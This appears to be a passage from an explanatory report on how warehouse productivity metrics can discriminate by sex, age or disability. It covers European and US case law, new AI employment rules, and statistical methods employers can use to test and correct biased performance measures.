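Royal Copenhagen, a ceramics maker, paid its workers a fixed amount that depended on their group, plus a variable amount that depended on individual output. One group of machine operators, all men, averaged about 104 kroner an hour, while a group who painted blue patterns, almost all women, averaged about 91. A union argued that the two groups did work of equal value and should get equal pay.

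The court ruled that the right to equal pay for men and women applies to piecework. But if two people do work of equal value and are paid using the same unit of measurement, one can lawfully earn more by producing more. Lower average pay among women doesn't prove discrimination by itself, because it could come from differences in individual output.

If workers can't identify the factors behind the rates or units used to calculate the variable part of their pay, the employer may have to prove that the difference in pay isn't due to sex. The court had taken a similar approach in *Danfoss*, a 1989 case about a Danish company whose staff had no way to understand their pay supplements.

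The court also warned against choosing convenient groups to compare. Women at the pottery who painted ornamental plates averaged about 116 kroner, more than the male machine operators. A union could create a pay gap by comparing only the lowest-paid women with a particular group of men, and an employer could hide one by choosing groups just as selectively. The groups have to include everyone in a comparable situation and be large enough that the difference isn't due to chance.

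The unexplained components that defeated Fujishige's complaint might therefore have counted against Amazon under this approach. The comparison isn't exact, since *Royal Copenhagen* concerned pay and her complaint concerned dismissal. The ruling also leaves national courts to decide whether working conditions and other circumstances, such as better clay or a faster machine, explain a difference.

### When nobody knows the reason for a disparity

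In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass before they could be considered for promotion. A report for the Home Office found that Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and that candidates aged 35 or over passed at about 37% of the rate of younger ones. The likelihood of either gap arising by chance was about one in a thousand, but nobody knew why the gaps existed.

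The Court of Appeal had said that the claimants must show why the test put their group at a disadvantage. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the claimants had to show that the test caused the disadvantage and could use statistics to do so without explaining the reason. The test also doesn't have to leave every member of the group worse off. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, said that the reasons for a disparity are often unknown, and that an employer can still defend a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

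An individual must have suffered the same disadvantage as the group, which here meant failing the test. The Home Office could try to show that a particular person had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up or not finishing. Likewise, a warehouse could defend a warning to an older picker by showing that she had spent half the shift on her phone.

Under this approach, Fujishige would not have had to prove that women received warnings because of their height, but she would still have needed evidence that they received more warnings than men. The *Essop* claimants had a report commissioned by their employer, a kind of evidence few warehouse workers have.

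In the same judgment, the court decided a second case that is closely comparable to the Merrill Lynch bonuses case. Mr Naeem was a Muslim prison chaplain whose pay rose with his years of service. The prison service employed no salaried Muslim chaplains until 2002, so on average they had served for less time and earned less than Christian chaplains. The Supreme Court accepted that the pay scale put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage, even though the reason for their shorter service might be innocent. Naeem lost because the tribunal had found the scale justified while the prison service was moving to a shorter one.

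The British court asked whether the prison service could justify the unequal result of its seniority system, whereas an American court would probably have asked whether the service had designed the system in order to discriminate. Under the British test, the employer has to support its justification with evidence, but the worker can still lose, as Naeem did.

### Federal retreat and state rules

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact rules, in an executive order titled *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In 2011 the EEOC had argued that a production-based bonus could be unlawful because of its inputs.

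The order doesn't change Title VII, which only Congress can amend. Workers can still sue for themselves, and *Mobley* continued for more than a year after the order. But they have lost an ally that could investigate, demand an employer's records and pay for the statistics. This matters a good deal for warehouse workers, since Obrien lost in large part for lack of data. The order also doesn't affect other duties, including the duty to accommodate pregnancy, which was the subject of the EEOC's finding against Amazon.

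Some states have moved the other way. California's rules on automated-decision systems, which took effect in October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to any computational process that makes or helps people make decisions about jobs, pay and other benefits of employment. The process doesn't have to involve AI, so the rules would probably cover software that ranks pickers by packages per hour and recommends warnings. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. Whether they tested the system for bias, and what they did about the results, can count for or against them in a lawsuit.

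Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI in these decisions. The law defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, which may not include a formula that divides units by hours. The rule could therefore cover a sophisticated model but not a crude ranking that does the same harm, though the state's ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

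In December 2025 another executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws either, and a general rule against discrimination like California's may be harder to challenge than one written for AI.

### The Platform Work Directive and the AI Act

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms, including delivery riders and drivers. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its requirements into national law. Platforms must tell these people about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. At least every two years, platforms must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how those decisions affect people, including whether they are treated equally. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system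 or stop using it. Any decision to suspend or terminate an account must be made by a human.

These rules are clearly aimed at rankings like the one Deliveroo used in Italy. They don't cover pickers employed directly by a warehouse, even if a wrist scanner controls their work more closely than an app controls a rider's.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. Employers must inform workers before using such a system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This last duty is the most relevant to packages per hour, because scan records that leave out zones or stoppages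 may not meet that standard for judging performance.

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so employers may have longer to comply.

Like the Illinois law, the AI Act applies only to systems that infer how to generate their output. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A model that predicts which pickers will fall behind would be high-risk, but a rule that warns anyone below 250 units an hour would probably not count as AI. A worker challenging that rule would then have to rely on the older law of indirect discrimination.

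## Testing a metric for bias and correcting it

An employer can test its metric without waiting for a lawsuit, because it has the scan log, the warning records and usually each worker's sex and age. It makes sense to check whether one group gets more warnings, then look for the cause before changing anything.

### Comparing warnings and dismissals

Suppose a warehouse has 600 men and 400 women picking orders, and in one year it warns 30 of the men (5%) and 40 of the women (10%). The figures in this and the other worked examples below are invented.

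The warehouse easily passes the four-fifths rule if the employer compares the shares of men and women who avoid a warning (95% and 90%). Yet women are twice as likely as men to get one (10% versus 5%). If 5% of men get a warning, 24% of women could get one before the ratio of women's to men's avoidance rates fell to 80%. For an uncommon penalty, an employer should therefore also report the ratio of the warning rates.

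A significance test estimates how easily chance could have produced the gap. In their study of hiring models, Bommasani and colleagues used this formula:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the combined rate. In the warehouse, p is 7% and z is 0.05 ÷ 0.0165, or about 3. If men and women really had the same risk of a warning, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

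The ratio does not account for chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, points out that small samples therefore break the four-fifths rule easily. In a team of six men and four women, a single warning to a woman breaks the rule if no men are warned, because the share of women without a warning falls to 75%, which is less than four-fifths of the men's 100%.

The z-test doesn't show whether a gap is large enough to matter. In a company with 60,000 men and 40,000 women, warning rates of 5% and 5.3% would give a z of about 2.1. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose half of all pickers miss a bonus, and so do all four of the deaf pickers. Chance alone would produce this result about 6% of the time, so a test with a 5% threshold couldn't detect bias against them.

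An employer with many sites should test each one, since good results at some can hide bad results at others. But if it tests 100 unbiased sites, about five will look biased by chance. When Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions separately, 17.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants before they corrected for the number of tests, and 10.6% did afterwards. Equal results for men and women can also hide other gaps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites an audit of a public employment system in which such results hid differences by age and salary level.

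Dismissals need the same comparison, but the analyst has to include people who left. If women tend to resign after a second warning, few of them will appear in the dismissal figures. The analyst can correct most of this distortion by counting everyone who worked there during the year and dividing warnings by months worked.

Workers outside the company may find such figures harder to get. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose scrapping the annual form on which larger employers count their staff by sex, race and job category. The form doesn't cover warnings, so it could not have settled whether a metric was biased. The agency also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, and the National Law Review reported that the final decision was projected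 for November 2026. Employers could still use the ratio, and Title VII would still apply to them.

### Comparing like with like

The gap in warnings could have many causes, so the analyst next compares men and women at the same station, on the same shift, with similar items and the same equipment. The analyst groups the scans by combination of these conditions, compares men's and women's seconds per item within each group, and averages the differences.

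With 20 stations, 3 shifts, 4 sizes of item and 2 models of scanner, there are 480 cells. A warehouse that logs millions of scans can fill most of them, particularly if pickers move around. But a cell in which only men work has no women to compare them with, and assignments are most unequal in such cells. The analyst should report how many hours of work fall into these cells.

If the gap disappears within cells, differences in work and conditions explain it. If it doesn't, the remaining possible causes include skill, help from supervisors, how well the equipment fits and unlogged breaks.

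### Splitting a gap into parts

In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a way to divide a wage gap between two groups into a part associated with differences in their circumstances and a part that isn't. The method works equally well for a gap in packages per hour.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours in the near zone | 75% | 50% |
| Rate in the near zone | 310 | 305 |
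| Rate in the far zone | 270 | 255 |
| Average rate | 300 | 280 |

The gap is 20 units an hour. Men gain 40 units by working in the near zone instead of the far one, and they spend 25 percentage points more of their time there:

explained part = (0.75 − 0.50) × (310 − 270) = 10

The rest comes from the differences within each zone, weighted by where women work:

unexplained part = 0.50 × (310 − 305) + 0.50 × (270 − 255) = 10

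This calculation values an hour in the near zone by what men gain from it. Using women's gain of 50 units instead makes the explained part 12.5 and the unexplained part 7.5. Neither version is more correct, so an analyst should report both.

The usual names for the parts are misleading. An "explained" gap can still be unjustified. If managers kept the near zone for men, the explained 10 units are the bias. The "unexplained" part isn't necessarily discrimination, since women might be slower for reasons unrelated to the employer. The gaps within each zone are often more useful than the totals. Women here are 5 units behind in the near zone and 15 behind in the far one, so someone should inspect the far zone, where the shelves may be higher or help slower to arrive.

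With more factors, the analyst fits a regression for each group, an equation that estimates how much each factor changes the rate when the others stay the same. The analyst can then estimate how much of the gap is due to item size, how much to temperature and how much to equipment. In the additive model from earlier, this measures the terms the log covers and leaves skill, unrecorded help and unlogged constraints together in the remainder.

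### Controls that hide the problem

Adjusting for a factor changes what an analysis measures. Suppose women matched men in both zones, averaging 310 in the near zone and 270 in the other. If women split their hours evenly between the zones, they would average 290 overall, against the men's 300. Adjusting for zone would remove this gap, correctly showing that equal work gets equal scores. Women would still get more warnings, because they spend less time in the near zone than men do.

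The employer therefore needs to analyze separately who gets the near zone. It could compare men and women with the same experience and shift availability to see whether their shares of near-zone hours still differ.

Adjusting for past performance can hide the bias entirely, as it did when the brokerages said they assigned accounts based on past commissions. Suppose a man and a woman both recorded 290 last month and this month, but she worked in the far zone both times and he worked in the near one. She is the better picker, but an analyst who matches people on last month's rate will see no difference between them.

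| Control | What the adjusted gap shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Zone or item mix | Whether equal work gets equal rates | Managers who give one group harder work |
| Months of experience | Whether equally experienced workers get equal rates | One group losing its jobs sooner |
| Last month's rate | Whether the gap is growing or shrinking | Almost any lasting bias |
| Time off task | Whether people are equally fast while scanning | Slow help, ladder trips and medical breaks |
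| Supervisor's rating | Whether people with equal ratings get equal rates | Bias that affects both the rating and the rate |

Leaving out controls can also mislead. If many women asked for the far zone because its shift ends before school does, the raw gap would overstate the effect of managers' decisions. A reasonable practice is to publish results with and without any control that the suspected bias could have changed.

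### Random rotation

The cleanest test is to assign zones at random. Each week a program draws a zone for every picker, regardless of their sex, their past rate or their manager's wishes. Over a few months, men and women spend about the same share of their time in each zone, so zone assignments can no longer cause a gap between their pick rates.

In the example, the near zone takes up 65% of all hours. If everyone spent 65% of their time there, men would average 296 and women 287.5, and the gap would fall from 20 to 8.5. Assignments would therefore have caused 11.5 units of the gap, between the two estimates from the decomposition. Unlike the decomposition, the experiment doesn't depend on the analyst having recorded the right factors.

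Because other things, such as the season, may change during those months, it is better to rotate a randomly chosen half of the pickers and compare them with the other half over the same weeks. If individual averages have a standard deviation of 30 units, data from a half with 300 men and 200 women would give the gap to within about 5 units. With 30 men and 20 women, the margin would be about 17 units, which is too wide to be much use.

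Rotating pickers between zones can't reveal a cause that is the same everywhere, such as shelves that are too high at every station. It also doesn't credit anyone for helping colleagues. Rotating pickers between supervisors as well would show whether some supervisors slow one group down.

The main drawback of random assignment is that output falls while people learn new work. Random assignment also prevents managers from giving difficult work to experienced people, which was useful at the Peruvian agency. Workers with medical restrictions can't take every assignment, so the employer has to leave them out of the random assignment and compare them separately. The employer should also suspend warnings for low rates during the trial, because otherwise chance would help determine who gets one.

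Some employers can avoid most of the costs of an experiment because their records already contain something close to random assignment. At the Kenyan flower plant, for example, workers filled empty places in the order they arrived.

### How a biased count passes a fairness test

Many employers now have models that predict performance, and they can use standard tests to check whether a model is fair. Some tests compare the accuracy of the predictions across groups, and others compare how often the model wrongly recommends or rejects people in each group. Both kinds need a correct answer to check the predictions against. If the employer uses the recorded rate as that answer, a model can pass the tests perfectly while repeating the bias in the count.

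| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate | 300 | 280 |
| Recorded rate | 300 | 280 |
| Error according to the record | 0 | 0 |
| Own contribution | 300 | 300 |
| Error in judging the worker | 0 | −20 |

This is label bias, in which the outcome in the data differs systematically from the one that matters. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls the use of such data in an audit the "biased ruler" effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) demonstrates the problem with models that outline objects in pictures, by deliberately corrupting correct outlines for one group. On a set of face photographs, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% shrank the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. An audit using only the corrupted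 outlines would have wrongly suggested that the model was getting fairer.

The same thing can happen in hiring. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment that sent about 40,000 invented CVs to real job openings in the United States. The CVs were comparable apart from the applicants' ages, yet employers called back 19% of young applicants and 14% of middle-aged and older ones. Sariola and colleagues trained models on those decisions. They tried a common remedy, resampling the training data until both groups had the same callback rate, and the resulting model seemed fair by the usual measures. When they corrected the employers' decisions for age discrimination and tested the model again, they found a disparity of about 10 percentage points.

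Their example shows why. Employers rejected 100 young applicants and 100 older ones, and a model recommends 30 of the young and 20 of the older, so the gap in mistaken recommendations appears to be 10 percentage points. Now suppose employers had wrongly called back another 20 young applicants, 15 of whom the model also recommends, and had wrongly rejected 20 of the older ones, 15 of whom it recommends. After correction, the model mistakenly recommends 45 of the 120 young applicants who should have been rejected (37.5%) and 5 of the 80 such older applicants (6.25%), a gap of about 31 points.

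The correction was possible because the CVs were designed to be equally good. Real pickers aren't matched in this way, which is another reason random rotation is useful.

Forcing a model to satisfy a fairness measure doesn't solve this either. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), such constraints fail when they rely on a biased outcome. Requiring equal results for both groups worked in one of its examples, but only because the bias there was a constant shift. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be adding 20 units to every woman's score. This would overcompensate women in the near zone, do nothing for men in the far zone, and treat people differently because of their sex, which discrimination law generally forbids.

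Adding more data does not reliably fix the bias either. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found that if a disadvantaged group's labels are biased, training on more examples from that group can make a model less fair. An experiment in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* shows how far a model trained on biased labels can go wrong. The researchers took real admissions scores for a master's programme, on a scale from 4 to 20, then raised men's scores by an average of 2.5 points and lowered women's by the same amount. They left gender out of the inputs, but the application documents revealed it, and the model's top 20% contained almost no women.

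### When an extra input makes a model worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that giving a model more information, such as each picker's zone, can do harm when the label is biased. If an input goes with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse, among people who are alike on the model's other inputs, the model will generally judge people better without it.

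The main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one comes from a more heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences. A model that uses the area as an input will still rate that person as the higher risk, because police there make more arrests.

Zones in a warehouse can have the same effect. Suppose each picker always works in the same zone, and the near zone adds 20 units to a picker's rate while the far zone subtracts 20. Suppose also that pickers in both zones would average 280 without the zone effect. Two pickers each recorded 280 last month, one in each zone. Removing the zone effect gives 260 for the near picker and 300 for the far picker. If half of such differences between pickers are due to luck, the best estimates of their own contributions are halfway back to the average,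 at 270 and 290.

| | Near-zone picker | Far-zone picker |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded last month | 280 | 280 |
| Best estimate of own contribution | 270 | 290 |
| Best prediction of next month's recorded rate | 290 | 270 |

A model given the zones will correctly predict a higher rate for the near-zone picker, who is probably the weaker of the two. Without the zones, it would predict the same rate for both, which is less misleading about their ability. The employer should therefore use the zones to correct the rates before training a model, not to predict uncorrected rates.

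Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on data modelled on the hospital records in which spending had stood in for health. They trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 inputs and a simpler one on 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. Whatever the size of the care programme, the simpler model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients. But an employer seldom observes the true outcome, so it has to make assumptions about which inputs to drop.

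*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends several checks on a proxy that don't require the true outcome. One is the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier research in which an evaluator imagines a model that predicts next month's packages per hour perfectly, then lists the concerns that would remain. For a warehouse, these would include the effects of zones, ladders, slow help and toilet breaks on workers' rates, which better prediction would not fix.

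Another check is to train a model on one outcome and see whether it also predicts other outcomes that experts consider reasonable. A model trained on packages per second could be tested on packing errors, or on how fast people pick after they change zones. If it predicted these well, that would be some evidence that packages per second is a sound metric, though weaker evidence if the same broken conveyor affected both outcomes.

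They also warn that an employer's decisions shape the data it learns from. The employer never sees how the workers it dismissed would have performed. If it sends pickers with low predicted rates to the far zone, their rates will fall and the model will look accurate.

### Fair to whom?

A warehouse could pass tests of group disparity by warning 5% of men and 5% of women chosen at random, even though the warnings would have nothing to do with how well anyone worked. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues more broadly that fairness measures focus attention on differences between groups and away from whether a system works or should exist.

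In one of the essay's examples, vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether the products predict good work. One video tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers mostly use such tools for poorly paid jobs, and a measure that compares candidates within one system can't detect that harm. Narayanan also wants more attention to explanations and appeals, which companies resist because they take people's time.

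This is a good argument against treating a passed audit as proof that a metric is fair, but a less persuasive reason to stop measuring disparities. Narayanan concedes that persuading decision-makers to add real appeals has been much harder than persuading them to fix statistical gaps. Without figures for each group, the women in the far zone might have only their own experience to point to, which wasn't enough for Fujishige.

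### Correcting the number

The most direct remedy is a difficulty-adjusted rate, which weights each item by the time it should take. If an item should take 12 seconds in the near zone and 18 in the far zone, a picker who handles 300 near items in an hour and one who handles 200 far items have each done 3,600 seconds' worth of work, so they get the same score.

The expected times can also be biased. Suppose a high bin takes tall pickers 12 seconds and short ones 27, and half the pickers are short. If the expected time is the average, 19.5 seconds, short pickers still look slow at high bins and tall ones look exceptional, even though the metric adjusts for bin height. Errors in the expected times can also lead to favoritism. If the software allows 20 seconds for an item that takes 15, pickers will want those items and a manager can assign them to friends. Workers can also check a simple count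 more easily than a formula with a dozen allowances, unless the employer publishes the allowances.

Logging the reasons for delays helps correct a metric for stoppages. Conveyors and scanners can record their own faults, and a button can record when a picker asked for help. Somebody has to enter most other reasons, and a worker may blame the scanner for a phone break or a manager may disbelieve a true account. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* suggests that audits of recruitment software check whether people override the software at similar rates for each group. A warehouse could likewise check how often managers accept explanations from each group. If they accept 80 of every 100 from men and 65 of every 100 from women, for gaps of similar length and cause, the correction is itself biased. More detailed logs also increase surveillance of workers.

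Adjusted targets suit workers with accommodations because the targets can account for both shorter scanning time and any slower method a worker has to use. They hold everyone to the same standard for the work they can safely do, though critics may say this is unfair to colleagues. A more practical problem is that adjusted targets help only people who have asked for an accommodation, and some would rather not tell their employer why they need one.

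Rankings complicate this remedy. If a warehouse warns the slowest 5 of 100 pickers and then excuses two of them because they are pregnant, it shouldn't warn the sixth and seventh slowest instead. Those two would then get warnings because of their colleagues' pregnancies, and they may well resent it.

### Changing the work

Regular rotation removes unequal exposure to bad assignments, but has the drawbacks already described. Redesigning stations can remove the cause of the bias, so nobody has to estimate an allowance for it. Lower shelves or adjustable platforms cost money, but the employer gets some of it back. In the stepladder example, a short picker handled 267 items an hour and could have handled 300 without the ladder. At a wage of $20 an hour, the extra 33 items are worth about $2.20 of labour, or $4,400 over 2,000 hours. If the new station costs less than that per picker each year,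 it pays for itself even without counting avoided injuries. A station that suits short workers may be uncomfortable for tall ones, so adjustable equipment is usually a safer choice than a new fixed height.

### Using several measures

An employer can combine the rate with measures of damage, errors, safe technique and help given to colleagues. The combined measure is less deficient because it covers more of the job, but it reduces contamination only if its parts have different flaws. A stopped conveyor belt worsens both packages per hour and time off task, so combining those two would still penalize a picker who works beside a faulty belt.

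Somebody also has to choose the weights. If the weights stay secret, workers can't tell what went wrong, and a plaintiff may not be able to identify the practice that harmed her. The admissions researchers tried a more open approach, replacing a general summary of each application's text with scores on hundreds of criteria that experts had chosen, such as coursework and work experience. Models trained on these scores reduced the disparities between groups and selected better students, even though the labels were still biased. Packing work has fewer records to score, and collecting them would take supervisors' time.

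### When managers review the score

Human review appeals to employers and lawmakers because a person can notice a stopped belt or a difficult pregnancy, but reviewers may not use scores even-handedly. In an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, which BusinessThink describes, 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee and could choose whether to use an algorithm's rating. About 60% used the rating when it was high, compared with about 42% when it was low. The managers' reluctance was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was faulty.

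Managers became more willing to accept a low rating when they could change the weights the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, but not when they could adjust the final score. When they could change the weights, 63% used the algorithm. The researchers attribute this to managers feeling that they understood the calculation.

The experiment measured leniency in general and didn't compare how managers treated different groups. But managers are closer to some employees than to others, and the supermarket study suggests that some managers have less contact with minority workers. If managers kept 42 of every 100 low ratings for people they were friendly with and 60 of every 100 for everyone else, the second group would end up with 43% more low ratings from the same scores. Adjustable weights could make this worse, because a manager who can set them separately for each employee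 can favour a friend. It would be safer for managers to debate the weights together and apply the same ones to everybody.

Even reviewers who treat each person fairly can produce an unequal result overall. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where judges began to see risk scores when they set bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. A company whose sites differ in racial makeup should compare how often managers at each site overturn a warning.

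Review also does little good if the reviewer sees only the number. Reviewers need to see the item mix, the stoppages and the worker's own explanation, and they need enough time to read them and the authority to cancel the warning.

### Coaching only

The mildest option is to use the count only to decide whom to coach, so that a mistake does much less harm. Employers object that some people don't work, and that a count with no consequences won't change this. If the count can't support a dismissal, managers' opinions probably will, and those have biases too. A compromise is to let a low rate start an inquiry but require separate evidence, such as an observed refusal to work, before a warning. That takes longer, which is a problem at a site with thousands of workers, though a smaller one if difficulty adjustments have already removed most of the false alarms.

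An employer should repeat the comparison of warnings after applying any remedy. Suppose the warehouse still warns 5% of its men, but the number of women it warns falls from 40 to 28, or 7%. The z value is now 1.3, so chance could easily explain the smaller gap. A remaining bias of about 2 percentage points could also explain it, and with only 1,000 pickers, the warehouse would need a few more years of records to distinguish the two.
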